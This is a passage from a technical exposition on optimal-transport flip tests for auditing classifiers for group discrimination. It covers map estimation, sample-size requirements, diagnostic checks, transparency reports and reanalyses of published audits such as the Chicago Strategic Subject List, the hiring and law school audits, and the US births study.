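De Lara and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true map at almost every point if group 0 has a positive density throughout a convex region. Later work showed that the region need only be connected. De Lara and colleagues also proved that the estimated flipsets converge to the true ones in size, provided that none of group 1 lies exactly on the boundary between the model's accepted and rejected regions. Data with yes/no features do not meet the density condition. The proof also does not show how fast the estimates converge, and Manole, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) write in *Plugin Estimation of Smooth Optimal Transport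 Maps* that they do not know whether a rate can be derived.

### Entropic maps

Entropic transport adds a penalty to the matching problem that favours spreading each person over many partners. A setting $\varepsilon$ controls its strength. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version quickly by rescaling the table of pair weights, first to fit one group's totals and then the other's, until both fit. Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps*, turned the solution into a map for new people:

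$$T_\varepsilon(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{g_i - \lVert x - y_i\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The counterpart is a weighted average of group 1's members, with the most weight on nearby people. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the numbers $g_i$. The map takes little computation even for very large samples and is still commonly used, for example in *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* (2025).

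*Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman, 2025) stresses that the entropic map is not a transport map, because it averages over possible matches. The moved group is less spread out than group 1. Suppose one feature has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so the true map moves nobody. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the entropic map multiplies every value by 0.78. A model that accepts values above 1 accepts 15.9% of each group but only 10.0% of the counterparts, so 5.9% of group 0 seem to be favoured. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 0.975 and these false flips fall to 0.6%.

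Querying the model about every partner and weighting the decisions removes the error in net flips, but it increases gross flips. In the same example with $\varepsilon = 1$, 12.8% of people in group 0 flip, half in each direction, because the penalty pairs people who are far apart. The auditor needs a small $\varepsilon$ in either case, but the Sinkhorn algorithm takes more steps as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

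### Fitting a network to the exact matching

Kim and colleagues' method, BROT, first computes the exact matching and averages the partners of anyone who has several. It then trains one neural network to predict each person's counterpart from her features, with a penalty on abrupt changes in its predictions. The method uses neither opposing networks nor an entropic penalty, and training is stable because it is a standard regression.

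In the two-feature test, BROT had the lowest error of the nine methods at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. It also brought the moved group closest to the target in two other two-feature problems and on the image data. It was among the best methods in a test of mapping untreated cells to drug-treated ones, with 48 measurements per cell. Two other methods matched the treated cells about as closely, but their transport costs were at least 60% higher.

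For a flip test, BROT still has the drawback of averaged partners, and a smooth network blurs real jumps between clusters of people. The theory covers networks that grow with the sample, but the experiments used networks of fixed size. Large samples are matched in chunks, without an analysis of the effect.

Kim and colleagues published their code, and so did the developers of the 2025 graphics-processor solver. POT, an open-source Python library, computes exact and entropic matchings. Black and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for exact matching and the Keras library for their network.

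### How much data a map needs

Statisticians measure the difficulty of estimation by the minimax rate, the best error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. For an optimal-transport map on $d$ features, Hütter and Rigollet proved that the average squared error cannot shrink faster than

$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2(\alpha - 1) + d}}$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case squared error in estimating the map shrinks at the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha-2+d)}$ (or $1/n$, if that is slower), where $n$ is the number of people in each sample, $d$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true map is. If $\alpha = 1$, a small change in a person's features changes their counterpart's features by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the rate is $n^{-2/d}$. A higher $\alpha$ means that the map's slope also changes gradually. Manole and colleagues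 showed that exact optimal matching of the two samples, followed by simple smoothing, attains the rate for $\alpha = 1$. For smoother maps, they attained the faster rate by estimating the two densities first.

The table shows how many times more people an auditor needs in order to halve the typical error.

| Features | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 |
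| 20 | about 1,050,000 | 256 |

With $\alpha = 1$ and eight features, as in the Chicago data, going from 500 people per group to 16,465, the number of white subjects, would cut the typical error by only about 35%. With two features, the same increase would cut it by 83%. These are worst-case figures, and the map may be easier to estimate for a particular pair of groups. The smaller group determines the accuracy, so adding black subjects to the Chicago data would not help much.

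An auditor with few records can assume a simpler map. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the formula for normal distributions from the previous section holds whenever a linear map plus a shift turns one group into the other, even if neither group is normal. The formula uses only the groups' averages and covariances, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the number of features. If the assumption is wrong, the moved group will match group 1's averages and correlations but not the shape of its distribution, and more data will not correct this.

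### What happened when a group was mapped to itself

Black and colleagues tested stability by mapping a standard normal distribution to itself, where each person's correct counterpart is herself. In each of 100 trials, they kept the same person, drew the other 499 members of her group and 500 members of the other group, and recorded her counterpart.

For a person whose features all equal 1, the network's counterparts averaged close to the right answer. Exact matching's counterparts were biased towards the average person, and the bias grew with the number of features. For a person whose features all equal 0, exact matching's counterparts varied far more between draws than the network's. An earlier network method, which fits an entropic matching, gave results between the two. The differences persisted when the features were correlated.

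Exact matching can only choose among the people in the sample, so with many features it often matches an unusual person with a more ordinary one. With two features, the closest of 500 people to someone at $(1, 1)$ is typically about 0.09 away. With 20 features, the closest of 500 to someone with 1 on every feature is typically about 4 away, which is nearly as far as the centre of the whole group, at 4.5.

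The experiment favours methods that tend to leave people where they are, as a cost penalty does, because that is the right answer here. The result shows that an exact matching of 500 people is a poor guide to individual counterparts, but not that the network would be as accurate for two groups that really differ.

### Categories and mixed records

Most records mix numbers with categories, such as occupation or marital status. A network or an averaged map can produce a counterpart who is 38% married, and the auditor has to round that value before querying the model. Exact matching avoids the problem because every counterpart is a real record. The auditor only has to decide how much a change of category counts relative to, say, a year of experience.

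Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, instead train a classifier to predict the category from the person's other features. They replace the category with the predicted probabilities, a list of shares that statisticians call compositional data, and then transport the probabilities in one of two ways.

- The first takes logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities, treats the results as normally distributed and applies the formula for normal distributions.
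- The second, Dirichlet transport, matches people exactly under a cost that depends on ratios. Let $r_i$ be the second person's probability for category $i$ divided by the first person's. With $d$ categories, the cost compares the ordinary average of these ratios with their geometric average:

$$\text{cost} = \log\frac{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_d)/d}{(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_d)^{1/d}}.$$

In German credit records, one woman had borrowed to buy equipment. The classifier gave her probabilities of 11% for a car, 79% for equipment and 9% for anything else. Dirichlet transport matched her to three men, two of whom, with a combined weight of 91%, had also borrowed for equipment. Under the first method, her counterpart had probabilities of 16%, 70% and 15%.

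The result depends on the classifier. For a person in the same data who had borrowed for a car, one classifier assigned a probability of 41% to a car and 42% to equipment, while another assigned 61% and 13%. The probabilities also leave out the person's actual category, so two people who differ only in that category get the same counterpart. If the audited model relies on the category, the test could miss the difference between them.

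The method for normal distributions worked less well when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. In US census data, 62% of men are married, 27% have never married and 12% are separated. With a detailed classifier, the women's transported probabilities averaged 67%, 25% and 8% for the same categories. Fernandes Machado and colleagues suggest that the logarithms are unlikely to be normal in such cases.

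The auditor must also turn the probabilities back into one category. Choosing the most likely category distorts the shares. If every counterpart had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, all would end up in the first category. Drawing the category at random with these probabilities keeps the shares right on average, but it makes some flips arbitrary, as random splitting of ties does.

### A checklist for the estimated map

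The checks below test different properties, so a map can pass some of them and still fail others.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Each feature's distribution among counterparts, compared with group 1 | A Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance well above sampling noise |
| Relationships between features | Correlations among counterparts that differ from group 1's |
| Net flips against the demographic parity gap | A difference larger than sampling error |
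| A group mapped to a second sample of itself | Nearly as many flips as in the real audit |
| Round trip to group 1 and back | People who return far from where they started |
| Average transport cost against the exact optimum | A cost well above or well below it |
| Refitting on resampled records | Individuals who flip in some fits and not in others |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference between two distribution functions. If a model used a single cut-off on one feature, the acceptance rates of the counterparts and group 1 could differ by at most this distance. With 10,000 people in each group, sampling alone rarely produces a distance above about 0.02. Black and colleagues report about 0.07 on both features of the hiring data. On the Chicago data, most features were below 0.06, but the trend in recent criminal activity reached 0.14. Their model did not use that feature,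 so the error is unlikely to have affected the flips.

Matching each feature separately would pass this check but could still lose every correlation between features. Black and colleagues therefore trained a regression on group 1 to predict each feature from the others, and compared its squared error on real people and on counterparts. For narcotics arrests in Chicago, the two errors differed by 0.30, on a scale where the feature's variance is 1. This weakens the evidence, because their model relied on narcotics arrests.

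For the hiring model, net flips under the map from women to men exceeded the 3-point gap by about 2 points. Sampling error is about 0.6 points, so most of the excess probably came from error in the map. This check only covers the places where the model's decision changes. It also can't distinguish one valid transport map from another, so a rotation would pass.

The control test described earlier measures the noise in flips. Both groups had the same distribution on three features, and their averages differed by 2 standard deviations on three others. The model could use only the first three, and Black and colleagues made it as erratic as possible by training it on random labels. The test produced 315 flips among 10,000 people, or about 3%, with 167 in one direction and 148 in the other. An auditor can run a similar test on the actual model by splitting one group in two at random and mapping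 one half to the other. The amount of noise depends on the model, the features and the sample size, so 3% is not a universal allowance.

An exact map followed by its inverse returns everyone to where they started. The auditor can compare people's average distance from their starting points after both maps with the average distance the first map moved them. A coarser check compares the flips in both directions. In the law school data, the negative flipset contained 835 of 1,008 black applicants (83%), while the corresponding flipset for the reverse map contained 8,943 of 14,649 white applicants (61%). The two shares should be equal, so at least one of the maps is inaccurate.

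The transport cost is the hardest check to interpret. On the Chicago data, the network's average cost was 1.64, while exact matching of a 2,000-person subset cost 2.04. No transport map between two groups can cost less than the optimum, so a lower figure can mean that the network did not move people all the way to group 1. In the cell experiment by Kim and colleagues, one network had a cost of 0.5, while the best methods had costs of about 4. The cells it moved were less similar to the treated cells than unmoved cells were.

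The network's cost can also fall below the exact cost for 2,000 people because the exact cost is too high. Small samples are harder to match than whole groups, so their cost overstates the true optimum. The auditor can estimate this excess by matching two samples from the same group, whose true cost is zero. If the excess is large enough to explain the shortfall, the low cost is no cause for concern. A cost well above the optimum means the map moves people further than it needs to, for example because $\lambda$ is too small.

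To test claims about individuals by resampling, the auditor repeats the estimation on, say, 50 random subsets of the records, with a new random seed each time, and counts how often each person flips. The auditor would then investigate someone who flips in 48 of the 50 runs, but not someone who flips in 25. Black and colleagues used one fixed random seed for each of these audits, so their results do not show how much the flip counts would change in a second run.

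### Confidence intervals for flip rates

An auditor can estimate net flips without the map by computing the demographic parity gap and its confidence interval directly from the two groups' acceptance rates. Gross flips depend on the map, so their uncertainty comes from both the choice of people to test and the estimation of the map.

If we treat the map as fixed, the first source is easy to calculate. In Chicago, 3.10% of black subjects received a worse label than their white counterparts. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.031 \times 0.969/41{,}560}$, or 0.085 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 2.9% to 3.3%. The reverse map gave 4.9%, far outside this interval, so an interval that ignores the error in the map can be much too narrow. The auditor should also fit the map on one part of the records and count flips on the rest, so that the map is not tested on the same people it was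 fitted to.

The theory for the second source is recent. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe results that give a confidence interval for the share of people in a set $A$ whose partners lie in a set $B$. If $A$ contains the people the model rejects and $B$ those it accepts, this share is the size of the negative flipset. These results apply to entropic transport with a fixed $\varepsilon$, so the interval is for the flip rate of the entropic matching. In the example above, that rate was 12.8% for two identical groups, although the true rate was zero.

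*The entropic optimal (self-)transport problem* (2024) proves the first result centred on the true map with $\varepsilon$ shrinking as the sample grows. The result concerns counterparts, so an auditor would still need a further step to get a flip rate. Until such methods are ready for routine use, a reasonable report gives the interval for a fixed map, the range of flip rates across resampled maps, and the flip rate when a group is mapped to itself.

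Statisticians have also used optimal transport to build hypothesis tests of group fairness. Such a test measures how far the data would have to move for the model to satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity, and rejects the hypothesis that the model satisfies it if the distance is larger than chance would explain. It evaluates the group as a whole with a known error rate, but unlike a flip test, it doesn't match people with counterparts or produce a flipset.

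## Reading the result: transparency reports and published audits

The size of a flipset shows how many people the model treats differently from their counterparts, but not why. To look for the reason, Black and colleagues compile a transparency report, which compares flipset members with their counterparts feature by feature. It ranks the features by how much, and how consistently, they differ between the two groups, and the auditor investigates the top-ranked features as possible reasons.

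### Two averages over the flipset

Each flipset gets its own report. Let $F$ be the positive or the negative flipset and $|F|$ the number of people in it. The report consists of two vectors, each with one entry per feature:

$$\Delta_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\big(x - T(x)\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{sign}} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\operatorname{sign}\big(x - T(x)\big).$$

The sign is 1 if the person's value is higher than her counterpart's, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. The auditor ranks the features twice, once for each vector, by the absolute size of their entries.

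In the example of five women and five men, the women with 5, 6 and 8 years of experience flip. They have 6, 7 and 7 fewer years than their counterparts, so the mean change is −6.7 years. The mean sign is −1 because all three differences are negative.

The rankings by mean change and mean sign can differ. If one person in ten has 20 more arrests than her counterpart and the other nine have the same number as theirs, the mean change is 2 but the mean sign is only 0.1. The mean change also depends on each feature's units, so the auditor should standardize the features before ranking them.

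Black and colleagues also plot each feature's distribution in the flipset against its distribution in all of group 0. These plots show which members of the group flip, while the transparency report shows how those people differ from their counterparts. The two can highlight different features, as they did in the hiring audit below.

### When the ranking points to the wrong feature

De Lara and colleagues constructed a case in which the transparency report misleads. Two features are independent, with variance 1, in both groups. Group 0 is centred at $(-2, -1)$ and group 1 at $(2, 1)$. The optimal-transport map adds 4 to the first feature and 2 to the second for each person in group 0. The model accepts people whose second feature is above 0 and ignores the first.

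People in group 0 flip if their second feature is between −2 and 0. They make up 68% of the group, and all of them are in the negative flipset. Each differs from her counterpart by $(-4, -2)$, so the mean change is also $(-4, -2)$, and the transparency report ranks the first feature above the second. An auditor who trusts this ranking will suspect the first feature, which the model never uses. If the model accepted people based on the first feature instead, 95% of the group would flip, but the transparency report would be the same.

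The remedy of De Lara and colleagues is to subtract a reference vector, the average change over the whole of group 0:

$$\Delta_{\text{diff}}^{\text{ref}} = E[X - T(X) \mid S = 0] = E[X \mid S = 0] - E[X \mid S = 1].$$

The second equality holds for every transport map, so the auditor can compute this vector from the two groups' averages. The mean sign has its own reference vector, but that one depends on the map. Subtracting the reference vector shows how the flipset differs from the group as a whole. For the five women, the average change over the whole group is −6 years, so only −0.7 of the −6.7 years is particular to the flipset.

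In the two-feature case, the reference vector is also $(-4, -2)$, so the subtraction leaves zero. The flips still show that the rule disadvantages group 0, but the report doesn't show which feature the rule uses. This happens whenever the map moves everyone by the same amount, because every possible flipset then has the same average change.

Subtraction works better when the map moves people by different amounts, but it can still rank the wrong feature first. In each row of the table below, the model uses only the second feature.

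| Optimal map | Model accepts | Mean change in the negative flipset | Reference vector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + 4,\; x_2 + 2)$ | $x_2 > 0$ | (−4, −2) | (−4, −2) | (0, 0) |
| $(x_1 + 4,\; 2x_2)$ | $x_2 > 1$ | (−4, −0.73) | (−4, 0) | (0, −0.73) |
| $(2x_1 + 0.5x_2,\; 0.5x_1 + x_2)$ | $x_2 > 0$ | (−1.07, −0.60) | (0, 0) | (−1.07, −0.60) |

The first row is the case above. In the second row, group 0's second feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The first feature ranks highest in the raw ranking, but the remainder correctly identifies the second. In the third row, both of group 0's features have mean 0 and variance 1. The groups have equal averages, so there is nothing to subtract. The people who flip have high values of $x_1$, and because group 1 is more spread out on that feature, their counterparts have much higher values. The first feature therefore still ranks highest,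 although the model ignores it. The mean signs are −1 for both features, so they don't show which feature the model uses.

An auditor who can query the model can check more directly by replacing one feature at a time with the counterpart's value and seeing whether the decision changes. In all three rows, replacing the second feature flips everyone in the flipset and replacing the first flips nobody. Black and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method of this kind, quantitative input influence, before anyone concludes that a feature caused the flips. However, a woman's record with one value borrowed from a man may resemble nobody in either group, so the model's output for it may be unreliable.

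De Lara and colleagues advise computing the reports when the two flipsets differ in size. An auditor who follows this literally would wrongly skip the reports for a model that meets demographic parity but still flips many people in both directions.

### The three audits of 2020

The paper that introduced the flip test applied it to three datasets besides the arrests example. All three audits used the neural network described in the previous section to approximate the optimal-transport map.

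| Audit | Mapped from | Mapped to | Features | Rule under test | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police list | 41,560 black subjects | 16,465 white subjects | 8 | Linear rule on age and narcotics arrests | 0.0005 |
| Hiring | 10,000 women | 10,000 men | 2 | Linear rule trained to equalize hiring rates | 0.0001 |
| Law school | 1,008 black applicants | 14,649 white applicants | Test score, grades, gender | Prediction of a top-half first-year average | 0.00005 |

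### Chicago: finding a bias planted in advance

Chicago's Strategic Subject List gives each person a score from 0 to 500 for the risk of being involved in a shooting. Black and colleagues labelled scores above 345 as high risk, which covers 10% of the people. An ordinary regression on the eight features relied mainly on age, and earlier research had found no significant bias in models trained on these data. They therefore built a biased rule themselves, which labels a person high risk if

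$$-53 \cdot \text{age} + 25 \cdot \text{narcotics arrests} > 65,$$

with both features standardized. Someone with an average number of narcotics arrests is high risk only if they are at least 1.2 standard deviations younger than average. One extra standard deviation of narcotics arrests lowers that requirement to 0.8. Narcotics arrests have a weak correlation with race (0.12), and they are arguably a worse guide to violence than arrests for violent offences.

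Of the 3,683 black subjects whom the rule labelled high risk, 1,290 (35%) had low-risk white counterparts. Of the 37,877 it labelled low risk, 4 had high-risk counterparts. The 1,290 people in the larger flipset were younger than black subjects overall and had more narcotics arrests, but gang affiliation, which the rule ignores, was about as common among them. Narcotics arrests came first in both rankings of the transparency report, so the test pointed to the planted feature.

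Black and colleagues chose narcotics arrests because black and white subjects differ on them. That made this an easier case for the transparency report, since a feature on which the groups differ tends to rank high whatever the model uses. They published the report before anyone had proposed reference vectors, so they did not subtract one from it. They also don't report how many flips the same rule produces without narcotics arrests, which would have shown how many of the 1,290 flips came from the groups' different ages.

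A second planted rule combined age with three features: narcotics arrests, times shot and times assaulted. More than half of the high-risk black subjects (1,968 of 3,683) had low-risk counterparts, and no low-risk black subject had a high-risk counterpart. The three planted features had the largest mean changes, but the trend in recent criminal activity ranked first by mean sign, although the rule did not use it. The learned map reproduced this trend less accurately than any other feature, so its top rank may reflect errors in the map rather than differences between the people.

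FairTest, which compares people with similar records, also found an association between race and the first rule's labels. It defined its subgroups mostly by age and the trend in criminal activity, and it attributed little of the bias to narcotics arrests.

### Chicago within each true outcome

In the audit within each true outcome, the rule labelled 5,002 black subjects high risk, and 499 of them (10%) flipped below the city's threshold. This flipset again contained younger people with more narcotics arrests, and gang members were more common in it. Narcotics arrests topped both rankings. In the first audit the rule labelled only 3,683 black subjects high risk in total, so the rule or the scaling must have differed between the two audits, and their flip rates are not comparable.

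Above the threshold, where the flips went in both directions, 216 of the 1,568 black subjects labelled high risk were disfavoured. The transparency report for this group again listed narcotics arrests among the main features. Of the 3,767 black subjects labelled low risk, 102 were favoured, and for them the two rankings differ sharply. The table shows five of the eight features, with changes measured in standard deviations.

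| Feature | Mean sign | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gang affiliation | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | 0.40 | 3.10 |
| Times a victim of assault | 0.02 | 2.04 |
| Narcotics arrests | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rule uses only age and narcotics arrests, and narcotics arrests did not change, so these 102 flips must come from age. Age ranks first by sign because all 102 people were older than their counterparts. By mean change, weapon arrests rank first and age ranks fourth, because a few people with very different records raise the averages.

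The age difference is a by-product of the matching. The city's score relies heavily on age, so the 629 white subjects above the threshold were all fairly young, while the ages of the 5,335 black subjects varied more. A transport map has to reproduce the age distribution of the white subjects, so it must match some older black people with younger white counterparts. The rule then labels the counterpart high risk and the older person low risk, so the older person appears to be favoured because of race.

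Black and colleagues warn auditors to expect this when two groups differ starkly. A domain expert would have to decide whether the heavy reliance on age is justified. Black and colleagues also consider this flipset of borderline significance because it contains only 3% of the black subjects labelled low risk.

The Chicago audits show that a flip test can recover a bias that the auditors put into a linear rule with at most four active features. They do not show how the test performs when nobody knows beforehand whether or how a rule is biased, and they did not test the algorithm that the city used.

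### Hiring: subgroup effects under near-equal rates

The hiring model favoured 1,215 women over their male counterparts and disfavoured 715, even though the hiring rates were nearly equal. One table in the paper's appendix has these two numbers swapped. That table is wrong, because women had the higher hiring rate, so more women must have been favoured than disfavoured.

The model is linear, with weights of 1.4 on standardized hair length and 1.2 on standardized experience. Multiplying each feature's mean change in the report by its weight therefore gives that feature's contribution to the average difference in score.

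| | 1,215 favoured women | 715 disfavoured women |
|---|---|---|
| Experience compared with counterparts | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Hair length compared with counterparts | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Contribution of experience to the score | −0.72 | −1.56 |
| Contribution of hair length to the score | +2.24 | +0.70 |
| Total difference in score | +1.52 | −0.86 |

The favoured women had less experience than their counterparts, but their longer hair made up for it. The disfavoured women had much less experience than their counterparts, and their slightly longer hair was not enough to compensate.

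Plots of the flipset against all women show that the disfavoured women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. Among women, then, the model was rejecting some of the more experienced candidates because their hair was short, which is the harm that Lipton and colleagues had described. The disfavoured women's report could not show this, because it compares them only with their male counterparts. An auditor who read only that report would rank experience as the most important feature, decide that it is a fair reason to reject someone, and look no further.

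Comparing the two reports with each other also removes the effect of any reference vector, since the same vector would be subtracted from both. The disfavoured women are 0.7 standard deviations further behind their counterparts on experience than the favoured women are, and their advantage in hair length is 1.1 standard deviations smaller. Hair length therefore separates the two flipsets more than experience does.

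Black and colleagues concluded from the favoured women that the model discriminates against some men, because it hires women over more experienced men based on hair length, which should not affect most hiring decisions. The same test therefore supports complaints from both men passed over for long-haired women and women passed over because their hair was short.

This audit is good evidence that a flip test can expose an affected subgroup even when two groups are hired at similar rates. But the data were artificial, with only two features, and the auditors already knew from earlier work that hair length was the problem. With eight or twenty features, an auditor would have to look for the affected subgroup in many plots, each showing one feature, and could miss a subgroup defined by a combination of features.

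### Law school: agreement with a causal model

Kusner and colleagues used law school records to illustrate counterfactual fairness. Their structural causal model assumes that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge that is independent of race and sex. Undergraduate grades follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on knowledge, race and sex. Scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, follow a Poisson distribution that depends on the same three variables. To produce a counterfactual, they estimate a student's knowledge, change the student's race, and generate new grades and a new LSAT score.

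Black and colleagues compared these counterfactuals with counterparts from their transport map. They first trained a regression to predict first-year averages from LSAT score, grades, race and gender. Both methods shifted the distribution of predictions in a similar way and pointed to discrimination. They then turned the regression into a model that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half.

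| | Causal model | Transport map |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants whose counterparts alone are predicted to be in the top half | 811 | 835 |
| Black applicants who alone are predicted to be in the top half | 0 | 0 |
| Mean change in LSAT score (standard deviations) | −1.88 | −1.43 |
| Mean change in grades (standard deviations) | −0.96 | −0.79 |

The agreement between the two counts was almost inevitable because the model placed no black applicants in the top half. A black applicant therefore flips whenever their white counterpart is accepted, so under any exact transport map the share of black applicants who flip equals the share of white applicants the model accepts. Two maps could pair everyone differently and still produce the same count. The agreement therefore shows that the two methods gave the model similar sets of white applicants, but not that they chose similar counterparts for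 the same person.

The reverse map, which flipped 61% of the white applicants, casts doubt even on that. In each of these flips, the model accepted the white applicant and rejected the black counterpart. If the model rejected all the black counterparts, as it did all the real black applicants, then 61% is the white acceptance rate. The two forward methods implied white acceptance rates of 80% and 83%, which would be closer to each other than to the actual rate.

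The two flipsets had similar distributions, although the transport map's flipset leaned towards black applicants with higher grades and test scores. Both reports ranked LSAT above grades and showed no effect of gender. The model does give more weight to LSAT than to grades, but a flipset containing more than 80% of a group must have nearly the same average change as the whole group, so these reports mostly describe how black and white applicants differ.

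Race was an input to the model, with a negative weight for black applicants and a positive one for white applicants. Because race changes for everyone in a flipset, Black and colleagues left it out of the report. The 835 flips therefore combine the direct effect of race with the effects of test scores and grades. An auditor could separate them by submitting each counterpart's scores and grades with the applicant's original race.

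Some agreement between the methods was to be expected from theory. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* proves that the optimal-transport map and the causal counterfactuals coincide when three conditions hold:

- Nothing in the data influences the protected attribute, and the attribute shares no hidden causes with the features.
- Every feature is a linear function of its causes plus a noise term.
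- The features are continuous, with finite variances.

Under these conditions, changing group adds the same fixed amount to everyone's features. The law school model comes close to this for grades but not for test scores, which it treats as a Poisson variable rather than a linear function plus independent noise. The causal counterfactual and the optimal-transport map can easily differ. Suppose the second feature equals $s x_1^2$ plus noise, where $s$ is 0 or 1 according to group. The causal counterfactual then moves a person from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2 + x_1^2)$. This map is not the gradient of any function, so it cannot be the optimal-transport map.

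The features were also on their original scales, as in the work of Kusner and colleagues, so the squared $L_1$ distance counted one LSAT point as much as a full grade point. The law school audit is one comparison with one causal model on one dataset, and that model is an assumption. If it is wrong, agreement with it is not evidence that a counterpart is who the person would have been in the other group.

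### An independent test on data with known bias

The 2020 audits could not measure how often the test flags the right individuals, because real data do not include a record of who suffered discrimination. In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) built artificial data for which this can be determined. They took two real datasets, used the outcome of one as the prediction target and the outcome of the other as the protected attribute, and made the target and the attribute correlate. They then combined the features of both datasets, either by placing them side by side or by multiplying every feature of one by every feature of the other. Because they had a model that generated the data, they could compute each person's counterfactual and check whether the trained classifier treated the person and the counterfactual differently.

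Castiglione and colleagues scored each test by average precision, which is 1 when a test ranks everyone who suffered discrimination above everyone who did not. The flip test with the original neural network scored between 0.63 and 0.88 on the four datasets with features side by side, and between 0.43 and 0.70 on the four with multiplied features, which have many more dimensions. When they retrained the network ten times, the scores had standard deviations of up to 0.29, so how well a flip test identifies individuals who suffered discrimination can vary widely between training runs. They attribute this variation to the difficulty of training such networks.

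Their own method, fAux, trains a second model to predict the protected attribute and checks whether the audited model responds to the same changes in the features. When the gradients (the rates at which each model's output changes with each feature) were normalized, fAux scored between 0.82 and 1.00. Without normalization, it did worse than the flip test on three of the four datasets with multiplied features. fAux also needs the audited model's gradients, which an outside auditor with query access usually cannot get.

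Castiglione and colleagues also tested the checks that Black's team had used to choose settings for the network. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the counterparts and group 1 was a useful guide to average precision, but the check based on regression errors, which is meant to detect lost correlations, was not.

Castiglione and colleagues also scored feature rankings on three real datasets: US census incomes, the Chicago list and a bank's marketing records. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the flip test scored 0.81, 0.84 and 0.75, and the best version of fAux scored 0.90, 0.96 and 0.81. These scores are weak evidence about transparency reports. First, the vector they computed for the flip test averages over all of group 0 instead of the flipset, so it is the reference vector. Second, they ranked the features by how much information each carries about the protected attribute and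 treated that ranking as correct. The comparison therefore measures how well each method describes the differences between the groups, not whether it finds the features behind a model's decisions.

### A flip test without a transport map

Some later tools use the name "flip test" for a different procedure. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing black-box models, includes a "flip-test" that compares each person with their nearest neighbour in the other group. These neighbours may not reproduce the other group's distribution, because many people can share one neighbour and some members of the other group may not be matched to anyone.

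This difference can change the test's result. In the example of five women with 2 to 8 years of experience and five men with 7 to 15, the man with 7 years is the nearest match for every woman, though the man with 9 is equally close to the woman with 8. A model that requires 10 years rejects both men, so no woman flips, yet it hires three of the five men and none of the women. Nearest-neighbour matching makes the all-else-equal comparison described at the start, and its net flips need not equal the demographic parity gap. Readers of a published flip test therefore need to know how it chose the counterparts before they interpret the result.

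### Births in the United States

In *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation*, Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic (2023) applied a multivariate map to a much larger dataset, the roughly 3.4 million births in the United States in 2013. About 12% of the mothers were black. The outcome was a non-natural delivery, such as a caesarean section, which happened in 34% of births. The two features were the baby's weight and the mother's weight gain during pregnancy.

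They did not audit a deployed model. They fitted one model of the outcome for non-black mothers, $\hat m_0$, and another for black mothers, $\hat m_1$, and estimated the effect of race at $x$ as

$$\hat m_1(T(x)) - \hat m_0(x).$$

A flip test submits both records to one existing model. Here the models can differ as well as the records, so the result combines differences in the mothers' features with differences in what happened to mothers with the same features.

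For the map, Charpentier and colleagues assumed normal distributions and used the exact formula given earlier. They published counterparts for four non-black mothers:

| Baby's weight | Mother's weight gain | Counterpart's baby | Counterpart's weight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,584 g | 10.8 lb | 2,392 g | 7.6 lb |
| 2,584 g | 46.8 lb | 2,382 g | 47.6 lb |
| 4,152 g | 10.8 lb | 4,086 g | 7.5 lb |
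| 4,152 g | 46.8 lb | 4,076 g | 47.6 lb |

The counterparts' babies are lighter, and the difference is larger for light babies than for heavy ones. The two features in the table hardly interact, since a mother who gained 36 pounds more has a counterpart whose baby is only about 10 grams lighter. Two separate one-feature maps would have given nearly the same counterparts, so the auditor could have kept the simpler explanation by rank.

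The adjustment changed the conclusion for mothers of small babies. When mothers with the same features were compared, black mothers whose babies weighed under about 2.5 kg seemed less likely than other mothers to have a non-natural delivery. After the adjustment, every mother would have been more likely to have one if she had been black.

With baby weight as the only feature, the estimated effect of the mother being black for a 2,500 g baby was 2.0 percentage points at equal weight and 5.5 points after the map changed the weight to 2,301 g. At 2,000 g, the figures were 0.6 and 7.9 points. Only 2.7% of non-black mothers had babies that light, and the estimate there depended on the type of map. The quantile map gave a counterpart weight of 1,595 g, while the formula for normal distributions gave 1,758 g and an effect of 5.2 points.

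Charpentier and colleagues had records for an entire country, which was too much data to match everyone exactly. In a parallel analysis of boys and girls, the table of costs would have had about 3 trillion entries. They therefore suggest matching subsamples and checking how the estimates change with sample size. They repeated the estimation with the formula for normal distributions on samples of 1,000 to 150,000 births. The average estimate was fairly stable, but the intervals around it were wide for the small samples.

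## Matching one feature at a time along a causal graph

When there are several features, the optimal-transport map's matches can no longer be explained by rank. The sequential map restores that explanation by matching one feature at a time. Murray Rosenblatt proposed it in 1952 and Herbert Knothe in 1957, so mathematicians also call it the Knothe-Rosenblatt map. The auditor must choose an order for the features, and a different order can match the same woman with a different man.

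### Building the map

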